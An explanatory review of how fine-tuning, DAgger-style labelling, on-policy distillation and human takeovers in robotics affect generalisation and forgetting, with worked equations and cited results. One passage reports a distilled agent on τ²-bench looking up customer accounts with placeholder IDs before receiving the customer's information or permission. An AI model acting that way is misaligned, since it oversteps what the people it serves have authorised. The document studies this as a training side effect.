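# How much step-by-step human correction helps or hinders a model's generalisation

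## What counts as correction and what counts as generalisation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained model to reproduce given target outputs token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers use it to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions, and roboticists use much the same procedure to teach robots from recorded human movements. The targets may come from people who have never seen the model at work, or from people who watch it and correct it, in some cases at every step. Such close correction could teach the model a method that carries over to problems nobody corrected, or it could teach the model to reproduce the corrected examples and little else. Determining which happens requires specifying what the corrector supplies, what "more" correction means, and what new material the model is tested on.

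### How supervised fine-tuning works

The training data are pairs of a prompt, *x*, and a target output, *y*. A complete target that someone makes without reference to anything the model did is a demonstration. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model for which OpenAI had 40 screened and highly educated people write demonstrations. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so as to lower a single number, the loss. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) defines it as the negative log-probability of the targets, summed over the dataset. Since a model produces text one token at a time, the probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss becomes a sum over tokens:

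$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The term π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model assigns to the *t*-th token of the target, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Suppose the target is 408 and the model writes numbers digit by digit. If it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the "4" and 0.9 to each of the other two digits, the loss (with natural logarithms) is 1.61 for the first digit and about 0.21 for the other two together, or 1.82 in all. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first digit, so training changes the model most there. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is the same loss developers use when they first train a model on raw text, except that this one leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to give answers rather than predict questions.

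In ordinary SFT, a correction is a target output that the model is trained to reproduce. The model never reads a remark such as "your second line is wrong", and it has no correction to read when it later meets a new problem, so anything it learned must be in its parameters. During training, the model predicts each token from the target's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. Any probability the model gives to a different answer also raises the loss, even if that answer is right. BlueDot lists this among the reasons developers do not stop at SFT, since most prompts have many good answers and the dataset usually contains only one.

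### The forms of correction

A correction is feedback on something the learner did. It can be a verdict, a replacement or a reason, and these differ in how much they convey. Suppose somebody asks a model for 17 × 24, and it writes out its intermediate steps (its chain of thought): 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, total 398. A corrector could respond in any of these ways.

| Form | What the corrector supplies |
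|---|---|
| Outcome verdict | "Wrong." |
| Step label | "The second step is wrong." |
| Replacement | 17 × 4 = 68, total 408. |
| Full rewrite in a person's own words | "24 is one less than 25. Seventeen 25s make 425; take away one 17 and you have 408." |
| Replacement with its reason | "17 × 4 = 68, because 4 × 7 is 28 and so two tens carry over, where you carried one. Total 408." |

The outcome verdict does not indicate which of the three lines the model should change. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, gives the similar example of a model that answers "21" to a sum. The verdict does not distinguish a wrong order of operations from a slip in the arithmetic. Researchers call training on such verdicts outcome supervision, and training on feedback about the individual steps process supervision. The experiments on marking solutions test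 which works better for maths models.

Labelling steps requires a convention for whether a step is right when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. The model's last line, 340 + 58 = 398, is correct addition of a wrong number. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. A larger model graded every token, penalising those to which it assigned a low probability. The heavy penalties fell on the words that began the mistaken line of thought. The final answer, though wrong, drew no penalty because it followed predictably from the preceding text. A human who marked every false number as an error would label the same text quite differently.

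Of the five forms, only the last three contain anything that SFT can use as a target, since a verdict has no text to reproduce. Developers can use verdicts to filter the model's attempts and fine-tune on those judged right, or they can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a person or a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. SFT raises the probability of fixed outputs, while RL raises the expected reward of outputs that the model itself has sampled. RL therefore learns from on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current student (the model in training). It matters that the data come from the current version of the student. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on correct answers that the same models had produced before training began, and the models still lost other abilities. Generating fresh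 answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced this forgetting substantially.

A replacement can also be used in more than one way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) considers what a developer can do with a user's edit of a model's draft. The developer can use the edited text as an SFT target, which drops the draft from the training data, or keep both and train the model to prefer the edit, which preserves the information about what was wrong. The full rewrite in the table is a borderline case, because a person who glances at the model's attempt, ignores it and solves the problem afresh has in effect written a demonstration that doesn't refer to the number 58.

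Corrections that give reasons are the most detailed kind. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback on text generation, argues that scores and rankings cannot capture in detail what is wrong with an output, and recommends asking people for comments in ordinary language. In *What if you said that differently?* (2023), human annotators located the error in a model's reasoning, named its type, described it, and then gave an edit that would fix it, all without revealing the correct answer.

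A correction that gives a reason contains more information than a bare verdict, but whether it helps a model more on new problems can depend on the training method. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared written critiques with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. On logic puzzles and competition maths, critiques led to better results when training pushed the model to give its revised answer as its first response to the original question. Without that push, first attempts at the logic puzzles were about the same with either kind of feedback.

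### Four senses of "how much"

More correction can mean more corrected examples, but even this count is ambiguous. Thinking Machines trained a student model on a single maths problem. The student attempted it 5,120 times, and a teacher model graded every token of every attempt. This could count as one corrected example or as 5,120. After the training, the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition.

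It can also mean correcting a larger share of the steps. In the multiplication, a corrector might judge only the total, stop at the first false line, or check all three lines. According to Thinking Machines, a reward for the outcome conveys a fixed number of bits of information per attempt, while grades on each token convey an amount that grows with the attempt's length.

Or it can mean how far the target departs from the model's own output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution over outputs lies from another:

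$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) applies KL divergence to single tokens, summing over every possible next token. Suppose that, at the first digit of 17 × 4, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2, and that after training it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is then 1.15. In the other direction it is 1.36, so the measure is not strictly a distance, and papers have to state which direction they use. If nothing had changed, both would be zero. Departure in this sense differs from the number of characters a corrector altered. The replacement in the table keeps the model's layout and first line but requires a large change in the probabilities of a few digits. The rewrite begins with 25, a number the model was unlikely to write, and much of the rest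 may also be improbable under the model.

The remaining sense is whether the model still gets help at test time. A student can get better at acting on corrections without getting better at the task on its own, and Song and colleagues measured how wide that gap can be. Their student was Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, stood in for a human corrector. The student attempted a puzzle, received a written critique if it failed, and tried again, with RL rewarding both attempts. On 200 new puzzles that asked for the shortest path through a small grid, the trained student reached 83.6% with a critique and a second try, but 38.4% on first attempts. A student trained on rewards without critiques reached 38.5% on first attempts, so practice with critiques had not improved unaided performance. Critiques did help on another puzzle (finding each cell's distance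 to the nearest zero in a grid of ones and zeros), where the student trained with them reached 95.0% on first attempts and the student trained without them 12.5%. When Song and colleagues added the training described above, in which the student learns to give its revised answer to the bare question, first attempts at the path puzzle rose to 83.0%. The critiques had therefore contained useful information that ordinary RL over two attempts had not taught the student to use unaided.

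### New examples, new kinds of example, and old abilities

Those 200 puzzles were the mildest test of generalisation, because they were new examples from the same generator as the 19,800 in the training set. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) formally defines this case as one where the training and test data are both samples from one distribution. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, the test data come from a shifted distribution. For a model corrected on 17 × 24, the problem 38 × 46 would be a new example of the same kind. A product of two six-digit numbers, or a word problem about 24 crates of 17 bottles, would be an OOD test if the training set held only bare two-digit products. Whether a test counts as OOD depends on the training data, so *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies tests by how the two datasets differ, with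 separate classes for shifts that researchers only assume and for several shifts at once.

Models usually improve less on tests that differ more from their training material. Song and colleagues trained a student model on writing stories, with critiques, then tested it on a wider set of writing tasks, including finance and law. A judge model's scores for it rose from 4.20 to 8.80 out of 10 on new stories and from 5.71 to 6.71 on the wider set. The two benchmarks have different scoring rules, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Sometimes performance on the less familiar test falls. Lambert describes a street navigation experiment in which SFT taught a model to give its moves as compass directions. The model got better at this, but its accuracy per step fell from 80.8% to 1.3% when the test required "left" and "right" instead. It had handled both formats before the training.

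Retention of old abilities is another separate matter, tested on things that the model could do before training and that the training did not cover. Chen and colleagues define the gain as the model's accuracy on the trained task after training minus its accuracy before, and the drop as the average loss of accuracy over a collection of other tasks. In their SFT runs, a high learning rate (larger changes to the parameters at each update) produced a high gain but also a severe drop. A low learning rate reduced the drop but never reached the same gain, even with more passes through the data. Thinking Machines found something similar when it trained an assistant on its own company documents. Correct answers about the company rose from 18% to 43%, while the score on a test of following instructions fell from 85% to 45%.

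The SFT loss measures only how well the model fits the training pairs, but training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every task. Some parameter settings that give a low loss leave the rest of the model's behaviour nearly unchanged and others do not, and the loss does not distinguish between them.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether a model forgets more when training moves it further from its original outputs. They took a small network that could recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to say whether a digit was odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even one. This gave them many sets of correct targets at different distances from the network's existing outputs. The KL divergence between the network before and after training, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96% of the variation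 in how much it forgot about clothing. In language models the figure was 71%. They then calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing outputs and used those as SFT targets, and the network forgot less than under RL. Because the corrections came from a formula and the network was so simple, it would be rash to assume the result holds for people correcting a language model. The experiment is still rare in separating how far correction moves a model from other senses of "how much" correction.

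### Why the corrector is so often not a person

Few experiments vary the amount of step-by-step human correction and hold everything else fixed. They are expensive, partly because people have to correct the same material several times, correcting a different number of steps each time. It is also hard to change one aspect of the amount of correction alone, because the different aspects tend to change together. A person who goes from labelling the second line of a solution to rewriting the solution has corrected more steps, moved the target further from the model's own output and changed the target's content. Any of these changes could explain a difference in the results.

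Much of the evidence therefore comes from studies that replace the person with a stronger model or a program. *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), which had people mark errors in machine translations, observed that earlier work had simulated such markings by matching the machine's output against reference translations, which left open whether a machine could learn from the noisy markings that people actually make. A substitute may err more consistently than a person, and it may also write differently. When Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents mixed with general chat examples, chat examples sampled from the model's original version preserved its conversational abilities better than examples from a larger model of the same family. If the outcome depends on which of two such closely related models wrote the examples, it could well depend on whether a model or a person wrote them.

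## Labelling the learner's own steps: DAgger, from theory to software agents

Covariate shift does most damage in tasks with many steps, because each action affects what the learner faces next. Suppose a student learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. The driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show the road from the verge. If the student drifts there, it has not learned how to steer back, and its next action is more likely to be wrong than its first one was. Roboticists call this kind of training behaviour cloning, and SFT on a teacher's complete solutions is the same procedure applied to text. The obvious remedy is to let the student drive and have the expert label, moment by moment, what it should have done. This corrects the student much more closely than a demonstration does, and it takes more of the expert's time.

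### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. Let a task have *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the student's rate of error in the situations that the expert visits. The chance that the student makes a first error somewhere in the task is at most *T*ε. After that error it may never get back to familiar ground, so it may pay the full cost on up to *T* steps. Writing *J* for the expected total cost, this gives

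$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, *T*²ε is 100, so every step could be wrong and the bound rules nothing out. It is also pessimistic, because a student that errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers would get only about 37 steps wrong on average, since its first error usually comes partway through or not at all. A student that corrected each error immediately would average one wrong step, so the number of wrong steps depends heavily on recovery.

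Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's labels in the situations that the student itself reaches. Leaving out smaller terms, its bound is

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With the same 100 steps and error rate, the extra cost is at most *u*. It is 1 if an expert could undo the error at once, and 10 if getting back on course takes ten costly steps. If an error cannot be undone, because the car has gone over a cliff or the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, *u* can be as high as 100. The bound is then 100 again and DAgger has no advantage, since labels that teach recovery are useless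 where nobody could recover.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage because ε means different things in the two bounds. For behaviour cloning, it is the student's error rate in situations the expert encounters, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the student itself encounters. The student's situations are often messier, and a student that matches the expert 99% of the time in the middle of the lane may well do worse on the verge.

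Nor is the quadratic penalty inevitable for a student that only sees demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses behaviour cloning with the log loss, the same loss that SFT uses, in place of a simple count of errors. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, the paper gives the following guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$D_H^2\left(\mathbb{P}^{\text{student}}, \mathbb{P}^{\text{expert}}\right) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

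Here *n* is the number of expert trajectories (records of complete attempts), and |Π| is the number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, that training could produce. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far the student's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's. The length of the task does not appear on the right side. The chance that the student ever leaves the expert's path is of the same order as this squared distance, and leaving it adds at most *T* to the cost, so the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*².

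This does not contradict the older bound. A student with an independent 1% chance of error at each step leaves the expert's path in 63% of 100-step tasks. If enough demonstrations reduce that share to 1%, the expected extra cost is at most 1, even if the student never recovers and nobody labels the student's steps.

However, the guarantee requires that the student be able to match the expert exactly, because its right side shrinks to zero as *n* grows. A small model that copies a much larger one may not be able to do this. The number of possible policies must also not grow too fast with the length of the task, as it would if the student needed separate parameters for every step. When these conditions fail, labels on the student's own steps may still be worth collecting.

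### Control and labelling

DAgger works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the expert's actions.
2. The expert and the student share control of new attempts. At each step the expert acts with probability β, and otherwise the student does.
3. For every situation that comes up, whoever was in control, the expert supplies the action it would have taken.
4. These labels join the ones from all earlier rounds, and the student trains again on the whole collection. β then falls, and the loop goes back to sharing control.

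The share β determines who acts, but has no effect on how much the expert labels. In an attempt of 50 steps with β at 0.6, the expert controls 30 steps on average and labels all 50. If β fell to 0.2, the expert would control only 10 steps and would still label 50, but more of those labels would concern trouble that the student had got itself into. "How much correction" therefore covers two separate amounts here. (When people take over from robots, they usually supply labels only while they are in control, which ties the two together.)

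Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the steering labels, and in Super Mario Bros. a near-optimal planning program supplied the moves. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in both. The learners played the same games they had trained on, so the results concern recovery from their own errors more than transfer to a new kind of task.

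*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) introduced AggreVaTe, in which the student acts alone up to some point and the expert then takes over and finishes the attempt. This shows how the expert gets out of a situation the student created, not just its next action.

### A software agent with a larger model as its teacher

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used this loop to train agents that repair software. Such an agent works over many turns. In each turn it might search the files, edit code or run a program, and it then reads the result. An early mistake, such as editing the wrong file, can spoil everything that follows.

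In this experiment, a model rather than a person made the corrections. The students were two Qwen3 language models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), and the teacher was a 30B model from the same family, specialised in code. They worked on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports and requests from GitHub with tests that check each repair. The experiment ran for five rounds of 512 attempts each. The teacher controlled every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the remaining three, so β never came near zero. Averaged over the rounds, the student controlled only 28% of turns. At every turn, the teacher wrote the action it would have taken, which became the student's target.

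Li and colleagues compared this with SFT on the teacher's own successful attempts, with RL that rewarded repairs for passing the tests, and with on-policy distillation. On-policy distillation is the method that Thinking Machines used when its teacher graded every token of a student's attempts. The student has full control, and each token *y_t* gets a score that depends on how probable it was under the two models, given everything before it (*h_t*):

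$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the score is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. The score doesn't include what the teacher would have written instead. In the terms of the earlier table of corrections, on-policy distillation grades each token, while DAgger supplies a replacement for each turn.

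The final test was SWE-bench Verified, another set of real GitHub tasks. The table gives the share that each student solved.

| Training | Who acts during training | What the student learns from | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL | Student | Test results for the final repair | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | Teacher | Teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher's score for each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
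| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then teacher | Teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | Teacher and student in a random mix | Teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The methods rank in the same order for both students, and DAgger also came first on 100 SWE-Gym tasks that Li and colleagues had held back. But its lead over on-policy distillation is not large. Li and colleagues could run 466 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so DAgger's 3.9-point lead with the 4B student amounts to 18 tasks, or about 1.4 standard errors if one treats the two scores as independent. On the held-back tasks, the same student solved 17 with DAgger and 16 with on-policy distillation.

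The comparison with SFT has a different weakness, because the two methods filtered their data differently. SFT kept only attempts that passed the tests, and the teacher produced one for 684 of the 2,338 tasks, or 29%. DAgger kept any attempt that ended with a valid submission, right or wrong, so its student had more attempts to learn from, many of which had presumably failed. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, using the 4B student and a fixed set of 100 benchmark tasks. SFT peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. More data alone therefore does not explain the gap, but the difference in filtering still could.

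A direct measurement supports covariate shift as part of the explanation. Li and colleagues had the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks unaided and measured the KL divergence of its token probabilities from the teacher's during these attempts. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. The student had begun to move away from the teacher in situations it reached by itself, even though it was still training on the teacher's actions. With DAgger, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

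Part of the gain from every teacher-led method came from getting the student to submit a repair at all. The untrained 4B student did so on only 52.1% of tasks, and SFT, on-policy distillation and DAgger each raised this to about 98%. DAgger's lead of a few points over the other two must therefore come from better repairs. Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classify the failures. Among submitted repairs that failed, 20.3% had syntax or runtime errors after SFT, compared with 15.9% after DAgger. They also point to repetitive loops, which made up 44.3% of the failures to submit after on-policy distillation. But that student failed to submit on only about seven tasks, so this figure rests on roughly three attempts.

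SWE-bench Verified is a flawed test. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "SWE-bench Verified", also rates the benchmark as flawed. Every student in the table faced the same tests, so the flaws undermine the absolute scores more than the ranking. Li and colleagues call the benchmark out-of-domain, but the shift from the training tasks is mild, since both sets consist of GitHub tasks and the agent had the same tools throughout. Li and colleagues leave open whether the training would help an agent that browses the web or analyses data.

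The experiment also doesn't show how much student control is best, because β stayed at or above 0.6 in every run. On-policy distillation, which gives the student full control from the start, had reached 13% on the 100 benchmark tasks after 3,000 training samples, compared with 20% for DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to a weak student's early attempts, which fail so soon that the teacher spends its effort grading hopeless positions.

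### Grading only part of what the student writes

In on-policy distillation, the developer can easily change how much of an attempt the teacher corrects by ignoring the scores of some tokens. Kong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, and also tested the student on tasks outside its training. The student was again a 4B Qwen3 model, and its teacher was a 30B model that had practised ALFWorld, a text game of household chores such as finding a bowl and putting it on the coffee table. The researchers used τ²-bench for a different kind of task, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

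Full supervision raised the student's success on ALFWorld from 12.9% to 85.5% but lowered it on τ²-bench from 41.5% to 6.6%. Kong and colleagues traced much of the drop to the student's habit of asking for the customer's user ID and, in the same turn, looking up an account with an example ID copied from the tool's documentation. Since the system does not deliver text that accompanies a tool call, the customer never saw the request. In 55.8% of conversations, the student made at least one call that depended on information or permission it had requested but not yet received, compared with 0.5% before training. A model made these judgements, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 118 of 120 sampled calls.

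In ALFWorld, an agent finds things out by acting and has nobody to wait for. The student seems to have carried that behaviour over to τ²-bench, where it was wrong. The teacher almost never behaved this way on τ²-bench, where it solved 46.0% of the tasks, so the student didn't copy the fault from it. The teacher could handle customers, but it corrected the student only in situations without them.

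Kong and colleagues then trained students for 20 updates with feedback on 10%, 20%, 50%, 95%, 99% or all of the tokens. To choose the tokens, they compared the probabilities the teacher assigned before and after its own training on ALFWorld. Tokens whose probability had risen came first, and those whose probability had fallen sharply came last.

With feedback on the first 10% of tokens in this order, the student's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 14.3% to 69.4%, about 80% of the gain from full supervision, and it scored 31.1% on τ²-bench. Extending feedback to 95% of tokens raised the ALFWorld score to 76.6% and left the τ²-bench score nearly unchanged at 29.9%. Adding the last 5% cut the τ²-bench score to 11.5%.

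The last 5% of tokens carried 41% of the total feedback, measured by the size of the scores, and nearly all of it discouraged what the student had written. In the control experiments, leaving out a random 5% of tokens instead did not protect performance on τ²-bench. Removing every discouraging score left only 3.6% on τ²-bench, and removing the 2% of tokens with the harshest scores, which carried a similar share of the feedback (44%), left 5.9%. It therefore mattered which tokens the feedback fell on, and the results do not support the idea that the student simply needed gentler correction. However, Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls did not match the strength of the actual training updates, so strength may still have played some part.

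Limiting feedback by position gave a less favourable result. In a separate experiment, Kong and colleagues trained the student on maths problems without tools, with the teacher grading either the whole solution or only its first 1,000 tokens. They then tested the student on maths problems with a Python interpreter available. Grading only the opening cut the share of attempts that used the interpreter from 71.0% to 21.6%, nearly as far as the 18.0% reached with full grading. But accuracy reached only 33.1%, compared with 38.1% under full grading, so the later parts of the solution had taught the student something more.

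Full supervision does not always damage performance on other tasks. When the same student learned to solve maths problems with the Python interpreter, its success rose from 41.5% to 51.0% on τ²-bench and from 12.9% to 40.2% on ALFWorld, although it had trained on neither. It became more likely to look up all the information a customer's request called for, and less likely to repeat a failed action. Adding τ²-bench tasks and a suitable teacher to the ALFWorld training removed the damage, and the student scored 68.9% on τ²-bench and 83.4% on ALFWorld. The harm came from a particular mismatch between the two settings, which a developer might not know about in advance. Choosing to leave out 5% of the tokens poses the same problem, since the τ²-bench scores showed where the harm began. All of these results come from one small student model. It already had some ability on the tasks that suffered,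 so the results also bear on forgetting under SFT and RL.

### A rule that the labels did not teach

DAgger gives the learner the right answer in situations it actually reaches, but the learner may still fail to work out the principle behind those answers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes such a case. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, had to write a program that reproduces the rules of a board game. A planning algorithm then used the program to choose moves. The models received written rules and records of sample games, and they revised the program whenever its predictions differed from the real game. The examples went into the prompts and the models' parameters never changed, so the experiment tests what a model can infer from labelled examples, not what fine-tuning on them would do.

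The game was a relative of chess played on a five-by-five board. Aguilar Martín left one rule out of the written description: if both generals survive to the hundredth move, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent ones. A sample of 40 random games has a 36% chance of containing no example of the rule, in which case no learner could use the records to distinguish the right program from one that lacks the rule. A program written without the rule correctly predicted every move in its sample but won only 28% of games against an opponent that used the true rules.

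DAgger-style labelling did not get the model to add the missing rule, although it should have helped, because it collects examples from games that the flawed program itself plays. Over three rounds, Aguilar Martín had the program play itself, labelled the resulting positions with the true game's outcomes, and added them to the examples. By the end, the examples included 11 moves that revealed the rule, and the accuracy check now detected that something was wrong. Another 54 examples from real play did not help either model. When the written description stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly at the first attempt, and the program won 53% of its games, about as many as an evenly matched player would. Each condition tested only one program over 30 or 40 games, so the win rates are rough, but inspecting the code shows definitively whether it includes the rule.

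A larger set of 120 runs, with up to 200 games in the initial sample, also produced no program with the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error reports had been cutting off the expected results, so the models had hardly seen the evidence. Another 12 runs with repaired reports also failed. In nine of these, the model corrected everything else and reached about 99.9% accuracy, but it still got the positions that depended on the missing rule wrong. The reports had included the correct results for those positions without stating the rule that connected them.

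## People taking over from robots: when, and for how long

DAgger needs an expert who can give the right action at every step, whoever is in control. This is easy for a planning program or a larger model but much harder for a human driver, because people steer partly by feeling how the car responds, and under DAgger the car often doesn't respond to their steering. Roboticists therefore often let the person take full control for a while and then hand it back. This is called an intervention, or takeover, and it is the most literal form of step-by-step human correction. The amount of correction depends on when the person takes over and for how long.

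### Human-gated correction

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) is a version of DAgger in which the person decides who is in control. The robot acts while the person watches. When the person considers the robot's situation unsafe, they take over, steer it back to safety and return control. Only the person's actions during takeovers are added to the initial demonstrations, and the robot then retrains on all the data.

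Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and further demonstrations on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 action labels from a human driver, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster and more steadily than the other two methods. All three used similar numbers of labels, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the steering seemed to lag for the driver, which made the driver's labels worse.

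The label count leaves out the time people spend watching. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the developer sets the desired amount of human intervention, and the robot learns when to ask for help.

### People step in late

HG-DAgger relies on the person noticing trouble quickly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model a supervisor who takes over once the errors of the last *w* steps add up to more than a tolerance α:

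$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here *c* is the cost the supervisor assigns to action *a_i* in situation *s_i*. If a drifting car adds 0.1 at each step and *w* is large enough, a supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 takes over at the sixth step, and one with a tolerance of 2 at the twenty-first. The late supervisor's actions may show how to swerve away from a tree, but not how to stay on the road.

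In simulated tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that the agent learned less overall from late takeovers than from prompt ones, even though delays yield recordings of a wider variety of problems. Some delays were unprompted, as when supervisors failed to react, waited to see whether the agent would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash. Supervisors may also become more tolerant as the robot improves and they begin to trust it.

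Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a similar pattern when they recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. They trained a separate reference policy for each task with RL to estimate how close any situation was to success. The robot's latest action was hardly worse just before a takeover than at other times, but progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The mistake that led to a takeover may therefore have happened earlier, in a part of the attempt that the person never corrected.

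Stalled progress only partly explains when people take over. Teegavarapu and colleagues used it to predict takeovers in held-out recordings, and it did better than a rule based only on the latest action. It correctly predicted 61% of the takeovers, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual takeovers.

### When to hand back

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a program to decide both when the operator takes over and when the robot resumes. The program compares the robot's camera images and its next planned movements with a memory of successful attempts. After two poor matches in a row, the operator gets control. The robot's policy keeps planning in the background and regains control after two good matches.

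They compared this with manual switching and with collecting more complete demonstrations, on seven tasks for a real two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. All the policies began with 30 demonstrations per task. The intervention methods then went through two rounds of training, each adding the takeovers from five successful attempts per task, while the policy trained only on complete demonstrations received ten more. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, with 25 unassisted test attempts on each.

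| Training data | Added control time per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | – | 30.9% |
| Plus ten full demonstrations | 465.5 s | 56.0% |
| Plus manual takeovers | 179.9 s | 68.6% |
| Plus automatic takeovers | 122.9 s | 80.0% |

Automatic switching used about 74% less added control time than the full demonstrations and led to a much higher success rate. Even manual takeovers led to a higher success rate than the demonstrations, with less than half the control time. These figures exclude any time the operator spent watching. A full demonstration mostly covers things the robot can already do, while a takeover starts where the robot has got into difficulty.

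Tang and Zhi give a similar explanation for the advantage over manual switching. They argue that people tend to keep control after the robot has recovered, and that this extra data dilutes the correction. This is plausible given the training procedure, which takes a third of the examples in each round from the new takeovers, drawn evenly from their whole length. If half of that data shows the robot doing what it could already do, only a sixth of the examples teach it to recover.

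But Tang and Zhi did not test the explanation separately. Automatic switching changed when takeovers began as well as when they ended, and it did not always make them shorter. When the robot had to fold a towel and pack it in a box, operators spent 112.3 seconds in control with automatic switching and 83.3 with manual switching, but automatic switching led to a higher success rate (84% against 60%). Trimming the ends of the manual takeovers and training again would be a more direct test. Manual switching did better on two of the seven tasks, though by only one attempt in 25 on each.

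Automatic timing can also cause many unnecessary interruptions. Tang and Zhi adapted two earlier monitoring methods to their robot and ran each on ten attempts that needed no help. One interrupted eight and the other nine, while AutoIntervene interrupted none.

### A few seconds of correction under a fixed budget

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that Collaborate*, held the number of recordings fixed so that more correction did not also mean more data. They trained two mobile robots to do jobs together, such as spreading a tablecloth or carrying a painting. Robot A first learned from human-operated demonstrations with a person as its partner. Robot B then learned from demonstrations made alongside the trained Robot A. Finally, both robots ran on their own, and an operator briefly corrected Robot A whenever their coordination began to fail, for example when it pulled the cloth before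 its partner was ready.

Each robot had 80 recordings. With the correction stage, 24 of Robot A's 80 were correction recordings; without it, all 80 were demonstrations. On average, the operator was correcting the robot for only 7.8% to 12.5% of each correction recording, or about 6 to 14 seconds, depending on the task. For the tablecloth task, this adds up to just over three minutes across all 24 recordings.

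This small amount of correction raised average success over four tasks from 51.7% to 61.7%. It had a larger effect on whether the robots slowed down or waited when a partner fell behind. When spreading a throw over a bed, they responded appropriately 68.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% without the correction stage. Robot A's demonstrations had featured an accommodating human partner, so they contained few examples of waiting for a slow robot.

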